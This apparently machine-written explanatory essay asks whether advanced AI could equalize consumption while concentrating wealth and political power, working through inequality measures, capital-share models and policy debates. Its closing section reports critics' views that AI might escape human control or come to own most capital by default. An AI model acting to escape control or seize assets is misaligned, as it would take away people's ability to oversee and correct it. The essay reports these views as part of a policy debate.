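# Could advanced AI equalize consumption while concentrating wealth and power?

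## What consumption, wealth and power each measure

Economic inequality is the uneven division of resources among people. Economists measure it by income, consumption or wealth, and a country can look fairly equal by one measure and very unequal by another. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make these measures diverge much further by making many services cheap for everyone while fewer people own the firms, chips and machines that provide them.

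In a hypothetical country, anyone can consult an AI doctor, lawyer or tutor as good as the best human one, free or for a few dollars a month. A few hundred people own the companies that build these systems, along with the data centres and robots. Nobody goes short of much. This country may have both the most equal household consumption and the most unequal wealth of any country so far.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), imagines a single owner, Simon Legree, who can make all the world's output from one watt of energy. Legree makes no profit if he hoards the output, so he has to cut his prices until other people can buy it. Cowen concludes that most of the returns would almost certainly not stay with capital. That goes further than his example supports. Legree needs customers, but how much he keeps depends on how much they can pay,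 and on where they get their money once he no longer needs their work. Everyone could have cheap services while Legree remained enormously rich.

### Income, consumption and wealth

Standard definitions of consumption, income and wealth appear in the OECD's *Framework for Statistics on the Distribution of Household Income, Consumption and Wealth* (2013), prepared by experts mostly from national statistical offices. Consumption is the use of goods and services to meet a person's needs and wants directly. Income is the continuing flow of resources that a household receives, such as wages, profits, rent, pensions, state benefits, and goods that an employer or government provides. Wealth is the value at one moment of everything the household owns, such as cash, a house, shares or a business, minus what it owes. Saving is the income that the household does not consume.

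A piece of arithmetic ties them together:

wealth next year = wealth now + income − consumption

For this to hold exactly, income has to mean income after taxes and gifts, and include any rise in the price of things the household already owns. Economists call this broad measure Haig–Simons income. Official statistics use a narrower one. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions* lists price gains as a separate source of change in net worth, alongside saving, large one-off transfers such as inheritances, and other changes, which would include wartime destruction. The difference matters a good deal for anyone whose fortune consists of shares.

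### Two households that spend the same

Suppose one household owns nothing, earns $120,000 a year in wages, and spends all of it. A second household does no paid work but owns $10 million, earns 6 percent a year on that, and also spends $120,000. Ignoring taxes and inflation, the second household receives $600,000 and ends the year $480,000 richer, while the first still owns nothing.

The gap then widens as the owning household earns returns on its savings. In the second year it earns 6 percent on $10.48 million, and if it never changes its spending it has about $16.3 million after ten years and about $27.7 million after twenty. With these numbers the break-even point is $2 million, since 6 percent of $2 million is $120,000. A household that spends $120,000 a year keeps growing richer if it starts with more than $2 million and draws down its wealth if it starts with less. A survey of consumption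 would show no difference between the two households at any point in the twenty years.

An income survey might not show much of a gap either. If the 6 percent return comes as 2 points of dividends and 4 points of rising share prices, the owning household's official income is $200,000 and its official saving is $80,000. Its wealth still grows by $480,000, because the price gains add the other $400,000.

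The usual measure of such gaps is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it through two strangers who meet in the street and compare incomes. The coefficient is the expected gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income.

| Measure | Working household | Owning household | Gini for the pair |
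|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption in the year | $120,000 | $120,000 | 0 |
| Income in the year | $120,000 | $600,000 | 0.67 |
| Wealth at the start | $0 | $10,000,000 | 1 |

A country's Gini coefficient can be interpreted only if the reader knows whether it describes income, wealth or something else. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the United States a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. International comparisons often mix measures. The World Bank series that Our World in Data publishes uses income surveys in rich countries and consumption surveys in most poorer ones, and income before tax is often much more unequal than consumption, as UNU-WIDER's *What is inequality?* points out.

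The Gini also responds more to changes in the middle of a distribution than at the very top, which makes it less useful for tracking concentration in a very small group. In a country of a million people where ten thousand own all the wealth in equal shares, the wealth Gini is 0.99. If one person then acquired all of that wealth, the Gini would rise only to about 1.00.

Wealth is measured at market prices, so it can rise even when the income from an asset does not. An asset that pays $100,000 a year forever sells for $2 million when investors want a 5 percent return and for $4 million when they will accept 2.5 percent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relies on this when it argues that falling interest rates have raised measured wealth inequality without giving anyone more resources to consume. That is right for an owner who keeps the asset, but it leaves out people who own nothing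 yet. If all asset prices double, the owner still holds the same fraction of the country's companies, but a year's wages buy half as large a fraction as before.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent. It determines how much unequal ownership of capital translates into unequal income. They note that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which has very little effect on the distribution of income because carrots account for so little of it. But they add that highly concentrated ownership of capital in general would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power, whatever the capital share.

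### Equal access, equal spending, equal welfare

A prediction that AI will equalize consumption could mean at least three things. Equal access means everyone can get the same service on terms they can manage. Equal spending means households spend the same amount. Equal welfare means their lives go equally well.

A household can consume more than it spends. In *Consumption and Income Inequality since the 1960s*, Bruce Meyer (2018) gives the example of a retired couple who own their house and live on savings. They may have no income and pay no rent, yet live comfortably. Partly because of cases like this, Meyer prefers consumption to income as a guide to well-being, and he counts the rental value of owned homes and cars as consumption. His other reason is that income varies from year to year, while people borrow and save to keep their living standards steady. His figures show that American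 consumption inequality rose much less than income inequality.

In national accounting, the UN Statistics Division keeps one account for consumption that households pay for out of their income, and another that adds what they receive free as social transfers in kind, such as public schooling. A chatbot that a private company gives away fits neither account well, because households don't pay for it and social transfers in kind come from governments and non-profit bodies.

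Cheap AI would widen this gap between spending and benefit. If a household buys one piece of legal advice a year and the price drops from $500 to $5, its recorded spending on legal advice falls by 99 percent, but it is $495 better off. Spending data leave out consumer surplus, the value a user gets beyond the price paid. Cowen similarly argues that if AI makes services much cheaper, real wages rise because the same wage buys more. Equal access to very good AI could therefore be a large gain for poor households even where spending figures hardly show it.

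Equal consumption would still not amount to equal welfare. The same free tutor is worth more to a child with a quiet room than to one without. A single adult and a family of six who each spend $120,000 do not live equally well, so the OECD has statisticians adjust for household size before comparing households. The OECD also holds that of two households with the same income and consumption, the one with more wealth is better off because it can spend more now or later. Lane Kenworthy had made much the same objection to Will Wilkinson's argument that material inequality in America had grown little because consumption inequality had grown little. According to Wilkinson's *Kenworthy on Consumption and the Value of Savings* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Kenworthy objected that money in the bank widens a person's range of opportunities. In the example above, the owning household could lose a year's income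 and hardly notice, while the working household, which consumes just as much, could not get through a month without pay.

### What wealth buys besides consumption

Wealth can provide security, and larger fortunes can also buy companies, which can let their owners decide what gets built and who gets to use it. However, control rights, the power to decide what a firm does, may belong to different people from those who collect its profits. Large fortunes can also buy political influence through campaign donations, lobbying or newspaper ownership.

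Almost none of the money spent on buying media companies or funding political campaigns counts as consumption. Under the OECD's rules, a billionaire who pays $1 billion for a newspaper has exchanged one form of wealth for another. His consumption doesn't change, and neither does his wealth if he paid a fair price. A campaign donation is a transfer, which isn't consumption either. In principle, a person could buy up a country's press and fund half its candidates while having the same measured consumption as a schoolteacher.

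In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions the category of consumption here, because many investments by the very rich are in effect consumption. He doesn't think unequal wealth is bad in itself, but he accepts the good counter-argument that enough wealth soon becomes power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to tell people that technology billionaires only wanted to refine their gadgets. Graham now says he has seen some of them tilt elections, pay for pardons and buy news media, though most still do not.

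How much political power wealth brings depends a good deal on its scale. A fortune of $10 million won't let anyone run a country's politics. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares fortunes with GDP, the value of a year's output. John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2 percent of United States GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote in January 2026.

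Economic leverage is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes or cooperation. Ordinary people can have it without owning anything. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately rests on this leverage, because the economy cannot run without the population as a whole. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that labour is valuable and that nobody can seize it from the person who has it. A ruler who locks workers up loses their work.

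Suppose AI takes over the working household's jobs and the state replaces the lost wages with a payment of $120,000 a year. The household's consumption and income stay the same and its wealth is still zero, so no figure in the table above changes. But its members can no longer strike, and employers no longer have to compete for their labor. The state could cut the payment next year without losing any output. Because economic leverage has no agreed unit, none of these statistics would show its loss.

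Hadshar describes how this might lead to a society where elections continue, candidates compete over handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear. Power is concentrated in this society because a small group makes the important decisions and everyone else is unable to check it.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about which inequality to fear. According to Zvi, the economist Tom Holden holds that only inequality of consumption matters. Trammell and Patel expect that once machines can do all useful work, almost everything will end up with those who were richest at the start, unless governments tax capital heavily. Hadshar fears that people can live well and still lose their political say. Part of the dispute is about values, but much of it is about facts: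 whether consumption has stayed more equal than wealth in the past, who gained from free digital services, how equally people can use AI and who owns it, how easily money turns into political influence, and what taxes can do about any of this.

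## The case that consumption is the inequality that counts

Many economists who study taxation share Tom Holden's view that inequality of consumption is the kind that matters. A reviewer of Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* on Econlib, an economics website, lists this view among the beliefs of public finance theorists that most other people find odd. He complains that Piketty, who wanted a wealth tax, made no real attempt in the book to persuade people who think this way.

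Part of the case is Meyer's point that income varies from year to year. Suppose two carpenters each average $70,000 a year. One earns $100,000 in odd years and $40,000 in even years, and the other does the reverse. In any single year their incomes give a Gini coefficient of 0.43, calculated as for the two households above. But if both save in good years and draw on their savings in bad ones, each spends $70,000 every year and they live equally well. Milton Friedman's *A Theory of the Consumption Function* (1957) builds on this idea, proposing that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. In *Has Consumption Inequality Increased With Income Inequality?*, the blogger Decker adds that researchers often compare incomes before tax, while people can consume only what is left after tax.

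Wealth then counts as consumption that has not happened yet. Over a lifetime a household can spend what it owns plus what it will earn, once we convert future sums into today's money. At 6 percent interest, $106 next year is worth $100 now. So, ignoring taxes:

wealth now + present value of future earnings = present value of future consumption and bequests

The two households described earlier each spend $120,000 a year, but one lives on wages and the other owns $10 million. Forty years of those wages are worth about $1.8 million today, so the owning household can afford to consume roughly five and a half times as much over that period. Economists who judge welfare by consumption generally mean lifetime consumption, so they can partly answer Kenworthy's objection that savings are valuable in themselves. In their view, savings count because of what they will buy, including groceries and rent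 in a year when something goes wrong.

If the household that owns a fortune never spends more than $120,000 a year, any benefit from the rest of the fortune goes to other people.

### What savers do for other people

The economist Steven Landsburg used this argument to defend misers in a 2004 Slate column about Ebenezer Scrooge. Someone who earns a dollar and doesn't spend it has produced a dollar's worth of goods and left them for others to use. Scrooge burns hardly any coal, so there is more coal for everyone else.

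The more common version of the argument is about investment, since most rich people don't hold their wealth as cash. The Cato Institute argued in 2026 that American wealth is overwhelmingly business capital, and that investing it supports higher wages and more jobs. David Henderson argues in *A Tax-Based Attack on Capital and Labor* that less capital would mean lower productivity and lower real wages.

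In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) sets out a model in which a tax on the return to capital ends up lowering wages. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after allowing for machines wearing out, and below that they would rather spend their money now. If a tax takes part of the return, savers stop replacing some of the old machines, and those that remain become scarcer and earn more. This continues until the after-tax return is back where it started. The owners have then lost little, but workers have fewer machines to work with, so they produce and earn less. The result depends on savers insisting on the same return however much capital there is. Albrecht thinks that is a reasonable long-run benchmark, but he accepts that it could fail.

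Trammell and Patel agree that the saver argument holds for the past. They compare capital to hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to use them and make those hands more valuable.

A wealth tax can also take a larger share of income than its rate suggests. Crooked Timber's *Which inequalities matter and which taxes are appropriate?* (2015) notes that if property returns 5 percent a year, a 2 percent annual wealth tax takes 40 percent of the income from it. One commenter could not see why that would be undesirable for big fortunes. Another thought a government might prefer to encourage consumption where plenty of money already flows into investment.

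The choice of measure matters for policy because consumption inequality and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions. A tax on large fortunes gives rich families a reason to spend faster (Econlib 2014), so it may widen consumption inequality for a while. A progressive tax on consumption gives them a reason to save, which widens wealth inequality.

### When capital does almost all the work

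Holden applied the saver argument to Trammell and Patel's fully automated economy. According to Zvi, he argued that when capital is the only input, taking capital hurts investment, so a government should tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel accept that taking capital would hurt investment. Growth today comes mainly from labour-saving technology, so a lower saving rate does not slow it permanently. But once machines can build more machines without workers, the economy grows as fast as its owners reinvest, so anything that reduces saving lowers the growth rate.

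Suppose robots and data centres return 30 percent a year and their owners reinvest all of it. In twenty years the capital stock grows 190-fold. If the government instead takes 2 percent of the stock each year and hands it out for people to spend, growth drops to 28 percent and the stock grows only 139-fold. Holden's worry is serious, because even this small tax leaves the economy more than a quarter smaller than it would have been. But by the twentieth year the tax brings in nearly three times the original capital stock annually. This is why Zvi thinks a very small tax could pay for a great deal of consumption, if people stay in control and can enforce it.

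Landsburg's argument about the miser is weaker. The goods a miser leaves unconsumed help other people only if they can get them. When production needs workers, his savings fund a machine that needs an operator, and some of the gain reaches people without capital as wages. In Trammell and Patel's economy, his savings fund a robot that builds another robot. They say wages might still be very high there, but they don't expect capital accumulation to raise them. The gain has to reach people without capital through lower prices, gifts or taxes. Leaving capital untaxed therefore does the least for workers in the same economy where taxing it does the most damage to growth.

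Human consumption is also a limited measure of inequality. If most output goes into building more machines, everyone could have an equal share of human consumption while it made up only a small part of the economy. This could also limit what consumption taxes raise. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect these taxes to work well as a main source of revenue while AI is displacing workers, but they may no longer raise enough at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources. Zvi makes a similar complaint about Cowen's proposals, which would tax humans but not AIs.

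Cowen expects falling prices to spread most of the gains from AI. By Zvi's account, Cowen would fund redistribution by taxing things people buy more of as they get richer, such as health care and homes in good locations. Zvi thinks this assumes the future will be much like the present, though he grants that it makes more sense for the near term, when AI has changed less.

Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, estimates how far labour's share of GDP could fall in the near term without reducing the income of workers as a group. Total labour income is GDP multiplied by labour's share. If AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, GDP after ten years is about 34 percent larger than it would have been, so labour's share could fall from 60 to about 45 percent without lowering that total. Anthropic's economists got almost the same result in their extreme scenario,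 which Tabarrok (2026) discusses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. In that scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than without AI, labour's share is 45.2 percent, and total labour income is nearly the same as it would have been.

In that scenario, however, income that does not go to labour rises by about 81 percent. People worried about ownership have good reason to object to this, while those who care only about what workers can consume have little to object to except the losses of particular workers, which are not visible in the total.

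*No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, disputes that AI companies could keep vast gains for themselves. It argues that they have to compete for customers, and that if AI replaced half of all lawyers and psychiatrists, people on middle and lower incomes would pay less for legal and psychiatric services. This argument about prices would hold whoever owned the companies, as long as they kept competing.

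### Fortunes that nobody means to spend

"Only consumption matters" can mean that consumption is the best measure of how well someone lives, that how much one person has compared with another matters little, or that large fortunes do no political harm. A person can consistently hold any one of these views and reject the others. Zvi, for instance, thinks people's absolute consumption matters most, but also that people are often right to fear that wealth will turn into power.

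Consumption measures welfare best for people who save in order to spend. Some very rich people don't seem to. On his podcast in June 2026, Patel pointed out that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is Meta stock. As controlling shareholder, he could have the company pay out its profits and spend them, but he prefers to let the wealth compound while Meta builds data centres. Trammell, one of the guests, suggested several reasons people might accumulate wealth without limit. Some want political or religious influence and end up in an arms race over what society believes. A utilitarian might want the money to create happy beings in the far future.

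The other guest, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake. He argued that most people eventually have enough and then want admiration, which is why past tycoons built libraries. Trammell answered that some people have always wanted wealth for its own sake, but they have not taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

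They did not settle how common such people are, but a few may be enough. Someone who never stops saving ends up with a growing share of all capital, so unusual preferences at the top matter more over time. Consumption remains a good guide to how most households live, but a poor one to what the largest owners, whom AI would make much richer, get out of their fortunes.

### Having enough and having less than others

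Zvi would not mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and neither he nor the people he loves aged or died. According to Zvi, Patel thinks extreme inequality is hard to justify even if everyone has $10 million a year to live on, because Larry Page's heirs would own galaxies thanks to investments made long before.

Patel's objection rests on more than envy. People often defend unequal incomes as rewards for work or good ideas. In the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, machines do the work and produce the ideas, so income has almost nothing to do with merit. A person's economic position depends on what their family owned when the change came and how much it saved afterwards. Zvi replies that it doesn't matter whether inequality is hard to justify. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt took a similar view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that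 what matters morally is that everyone has enough. Derek Parfit's "levelling down" objection also supports Zvi, since destroying the heirs' galaxies would make the world more equal but benefit nobody. Patel can easily answer that objection, because he wants to share the galaxies out.

The disagreement is partly about values, and I doubt that any data would end it.

Relative wealth can also change what people are able to consume, which should concern even someone who cares only about absolute levels. The number of beautiful beaches is fixed, and Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the best one. A household on $10 million a year would be outbid. Imas described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a single print by a human artist far above one made by AI, but the price of the human print fell sharply when there were 500 copies,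 while the price of the AI print stayed the same. If people keep wanting scarce things that only humans can provide, relative wealth will determine who gets them, however cheap everything else becomes. Imas stresses that nobody has the data to know how much of future spending would go on such things.

Zvi cites a recent meta-study in Nature as evidence that inequality does little harm in itself. The study concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health, but it can only cover inequality of the kind countries have already had. According to Trammell and Patel, the highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect something like 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return.

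### Keeping money out of politics

Zvi would be happy with $10 million a year while other people own galaxies, provided that the political order is stable enough for him to enjoy it in peace. A reader replied that he was taking this stability for granted when inequality threatens it. For this reader, the question that matters is whether people who feel they have no stake in the existing order will go on respecting property rights and democratic government, not whether inequality makes individuals unhappy.

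Defenders of the consumption view may reply that a country can regulate political money without limiting wealth. It can cap donations, fund campaigns publicly, make lobbyists disclose their clients and stop one person from owning most of the press. A billionaire would keep the fortune but could no longer use it to buy an election. Owning something everyone needs also does not always bring power. Imas gave the example of Con Edison, the New York electricity company, which is a monopoly but does not have great political or social power. He said this was because users received most of the benefits of electricity.

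Trammell and Patel give this reply some support. They think democracy could survive after labour loses most of its economic value. They compare it to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people now maintain by going to the gym. Political equality might likewise need deliberate upkeep once it is no longer a by-product of the need for workers.

Such rules on political money can be hard to enforce, because money can also reach the people who enforce them. Paul Graham's examples of technology billionaires in politics included bribes for pardons, and bribing a president is already a crime in the United States. Some of the rules are also hard to pass. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down caps on campaign spending, though it left limits on donations in place. And the owner of a leading AI company can greatly affect a country by choosing whom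 to supply, which no campaign finance law covers. The reply is most convincing where fortunes are small compared with the state and the rules are in place before those fortunes grow.

Trammell and Patel disagree with Holden here. They concede that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But they reject relying on this tax alone if people dislike unequal wealth for political reasons, because ownership of capital would still eventually become completely concentrated.

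Equalizing consumption through government cheques would also leave people dependent on whoever was in power. Imas thought it safer for people to own shares, because they would then have property rights in the capital itself.

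## The case that AI will concentrate ownership

In December 2025 Trammell and Patel argued that full automation would eventually leave almost everything to the people who were richest when it arrived, or to their heirs. They define full automation as a state in which machines are abundant and can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work and even earn high wages, but nothing they valued would depend on their work.

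Thomas Piketty argues that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so wealth keeps concentrating until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel accept his observations about saving and returns. They think he was wrong about the past because he missed how much capital accumulation has helped workers, and they expect AI to end that help.

### Why more capital has meant higher wages

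A workshop with ten carpenters and ten saws gains little from an eleventh saw, because nobody is free to use it. Trammell and Patel illustrate the effect on owners' incomes with a desert where a few people own all the oases and sell water at a high price. One owner who digs a new well earns more. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so far that their combined income drops, while the people who drink the water gain.

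Economists measure how easily firms swap workers for machines by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In an example from Albrecht, wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, which makes σ equal to 2. Capital and labour are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. In a competitive economy with fixed technology, the standard formula is:

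capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

For an economy whose capital share starts at 40 percent, the formula gives these capital shares as machines pile up:

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Twice as much | 25% | 40% | 49% |
| 10 times as much | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| 100 times as much | 0.7% | 40% | 87% |

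Most of the evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also note that inventors have mostly worked on saving labour, which would be odd if labour were not what limited output. Those inventions let each worker use more machines, so capital's share stayed roughly level instead of collapsing as it does in the first column. Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarcer relative to output and yet its share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel think the heavy regulation of capital in those years may explain this.

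Even highly automated industries still depend on workers further back in the supply chain. Trammell said on Patel's podcast that the capital share in American computer and electronics production is about 50 percent and very stable, once the work that went into the machines is counted. He expects the capital share to reach 100 percent for at least some goods.

### When machines can build machines

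If a robot can do the carpenter's job, the eleventh saw no longer lacks a carpenter. The simplest model of such an economy is

Y = A × K

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital and A is what each unit of capital produces in a year. Say that $100 of machines makes $40 of output and that $30 of this goes to replace machines that wear out. The owners are left with $10, a 10 percent return, and they get the same 10 percent whether the economy has a thousand machines or a trillion. Doubling the machines doubles the output. Labour does not appear in the formula at all, so the capital share is 1.

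Where production needs workers, the return on capital falls as machines accumulate, until people save only enough to replace worn-out machines. In the AK economy, reinvestment is enough to keep output growing, and an invention that raises A makes growth permanently faster. The richest countries have instead grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries, which Trammell and Patel treat as another sign that the AK economy has not arrived.

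People could still earn wages next to such machines. If one worker does exactly what one robot does, the worker earns whatever the robot rents for, and labour's share of income shrinks only because robots come to outnumber people. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell compares workers in this position to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were alone in the world, but far less than the rest of the world combined. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share falls, though Trammell also thinks they could fall to zero.

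### How unequal saving compounds

An economy that runs on capital does not have to become steadily more unequal. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander considers a future in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth would stay the same. Trammell and Patel's income Gini of 0.95 rests on the same assumption of equal returns, along with equal saving rates, equal taxes and no sudden losses. They do not expect saving rates or returns to be equal.

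Suppose all income in an economy comes from capital, which returns 10 percent a year. One group starts with 35 percent of all wealth and saves 90 percent of its income, so its wealth grows by 9 percent a year. Another group saves 50 percent of its income, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year.

| Years | High savers' share of wealth | High savers' share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 10% |
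| 25 | 58% | 22% |
| 50 | 78% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 82% |

Nobody gets poorer in this scenario, and the low savers' wealth and consumption both grow more than elevenfold in fifty years. At that point they still account for most consumption but own less than a quarter of the wealth, so consumption figures greatly understate how far ownership has shifted. Over a century, consumption shares largely catch up with wealth shares, because the high savers own nearly everything by then and consume a great deal even though they spend only a tenth of their income.

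Higher returns for the rich speed this up. If the high savers earned 12 percent while everyone else earned 10, they would hold about 89 percent of wealth after fifty years. Trammell and Patel expect such a gap because some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can spread, and fast-growing firms now stay private for longer. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the best returns. Trammell has since sounded less worried about access, saying on Patel's podcast that investing in the whole economy is already not very hard and that, if he had to guess, it would get easier.

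Differences in risk-taking can also concentrate ownership. An investor who follows the Kelly rule stakes the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which roughly means maximizing its long-run growth rate. If everyone saved equally and could buy the same investments, the people who invested close to this rule would almost certainly own nearly everything, given enough time.

Differences in saving would also divide people who start with nothing. Alexander imagines a year in which investments return a thousandfold and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next $50,000. Investing would help the poor catch up with luckier neighbours, but hardly with anyone who started the year with $1 billion.

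### Could capital take all of national income?

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make capital and labour gross substitutes and that capital's share will rise, perhaps from 30 percent to 70. But he disputes the claim that it will then reach 100 percent, arguing that this would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task or if capital kept growing without limit.

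For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. Albrecht thinks AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. Patient savers want another 3 percent, so machines must earn 33 percent a year no matter how much capital has accumulated. The machines in the example above earn enough, making $40 for every $100 invested. If they made $32, owners would earn 2 percent after replacement costs, and patient savers would stop adding machines. Capital's share might then settle at 70 or 80 percent.

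The 33 percent hurdle is probably too high. A chip that loses value because a better one has come out can still do the same work as before. Its owner has lost money, but the same progress lets the next dollar saved buy a more productive machine. Only physical wear reduces what existing machines can do, and Albrecht suggests that wear might be 5 percent a year.

His argument is stronger for land and energy, since a shortage of either could bring back diminishing returns. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn no more than about 5 percent of world income and that this share shows few signs of rising, though they expect resource income to dominate once robot factories and solar panels fill the planet. Even if land became scarce, the shortage would raise landowners' incomes, which would not help workers who own no land.

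Albrecht also worries about the transition, which he thinks could last for decades. Workers still matter during that time, and policies designed for the endpoint could hurt them. Zvi replies that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour in a scenario where it has replaced all of it, though the two are mostly talking about different periods.

### Will people keep paying for people?

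People might still do some work even if machines could do all of it, because buyers may care who does it. Séb Krier, whose view appears in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker*, gives the example of concerts, which people pay a lot to attend. Imas, who develops the idea most fully, uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where a person's involvement is part of the value, including care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and art. On Patel's podcast, he described a doctor whose paperwork is all automated but whose patients still pay to hear a diagnosis from a person.

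In *What will be scarce?*, Imas offers suggestive evidence for this. Starbucks automated more of its work, concluded that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In the art-print experiment, being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to that of an AI-made one, a smaller contrast than he drew on the podcast. Nearly 50 million Americans work in the sectors he has in mind. He claims only that labour's share will not shrink to zero.

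Trammell shows how powerful this effect could be. In Forethought's essay he writes down a person's satisfaction as

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only up to 1, so this person is hardly sentimental about human service. But he also tires of machine-made goods. With L fixed at 1, he would spend about 9 percent of his budget on people when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then another robot-built car is worth almost nothing to him, and the concert is worth what it always was.

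Even if robots could build more robots, labour's share of income would not necessarily be low. Capital could grow without human labour, as in the AK model, while consumers spent most of their money on work done by other people.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend any extra income on singers. But singers' share of spending is still close to zero, because people now buy things like cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola Original fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as rivals brought out new drinks. Time also limits demand for human performers, since an evening spent watching one can't be spent on machine-made entertainment, which may be much better in every other way.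 And there may be no natural limit to some kinds of spending, such as spending on an arms race that the biggest spender is almost certain to win.

Imas answers that singers are the wrong example because the relational sector is much broader, and that rich people today lean towards human services even though they can already buy many kinds of automated goods. Trammell replies, in a comment under that essay, that nobody can learn much from today's billionaires about goods that don't exist yet. Both men rely on research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income has fallen anyway because technology had a larger effect in the opposite direction. History so far supports Trammell on the direction of the change, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the fall.

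Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the pessimists are choosing which parts of human nature will survive. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* he argues that anyone who expects envy to persist amid abundance should expect people to go on wanting other people too. That seems fair, but it does not settle who would own things. Once machines do all the investing, workers earn money only from consumption, so

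labour share = share of income consumed × share of consumption spent on human services

If owners save 90 percent of national income, labour's share cannot exceed 10 percent, even if every dollar of consumption pays human workers. If only half of it does, labour's share would be 5 percent. The savers who never have enough, whom Trammell and Imas discussed on Patel's podcast, therefore accumulate wealth while shrinking the part of the economy that employs people.

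### Whose property would it be?

Some critics accept the arithmetic but reject the assumptions behind it. Zvi says the conclusion follows very obviously from the premises once the unstated ones are included. Those premises require humans to stay in control, remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly in a world of minds far better than theirs, while everyone keeps respecting property claims of any size. He finds this combination absurd.

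Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, compares relying on legal title against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, notes that property rights have not survived past changes of this size. Thompson finds it odd to suppose that AI would become so capable yet stay under human control and 2025 property law. He thinks it more realistic that AI escapes control, and he expects ideas about property to change a good deal if things go well.

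The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has a narrower objection that does not depend on AIs revolting. Commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay, he argued that AIs will own the capital by default. He reasoned that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs will know better than human investors which kinds will matter. People who hold a broad mix of older assets would see their share shrink towards zero, even if no one stole from them. In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he writes that most economic modelling of a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) is irrelevant or actively misleading. He thinks economists let the parameters change but assume that the structure stays the same.

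Trammell and Patel explore what follows if Piketty's account of inequality is right for an economy that grows through capital. They do not claim that the future must look like their model. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but not of using it as a forecast.

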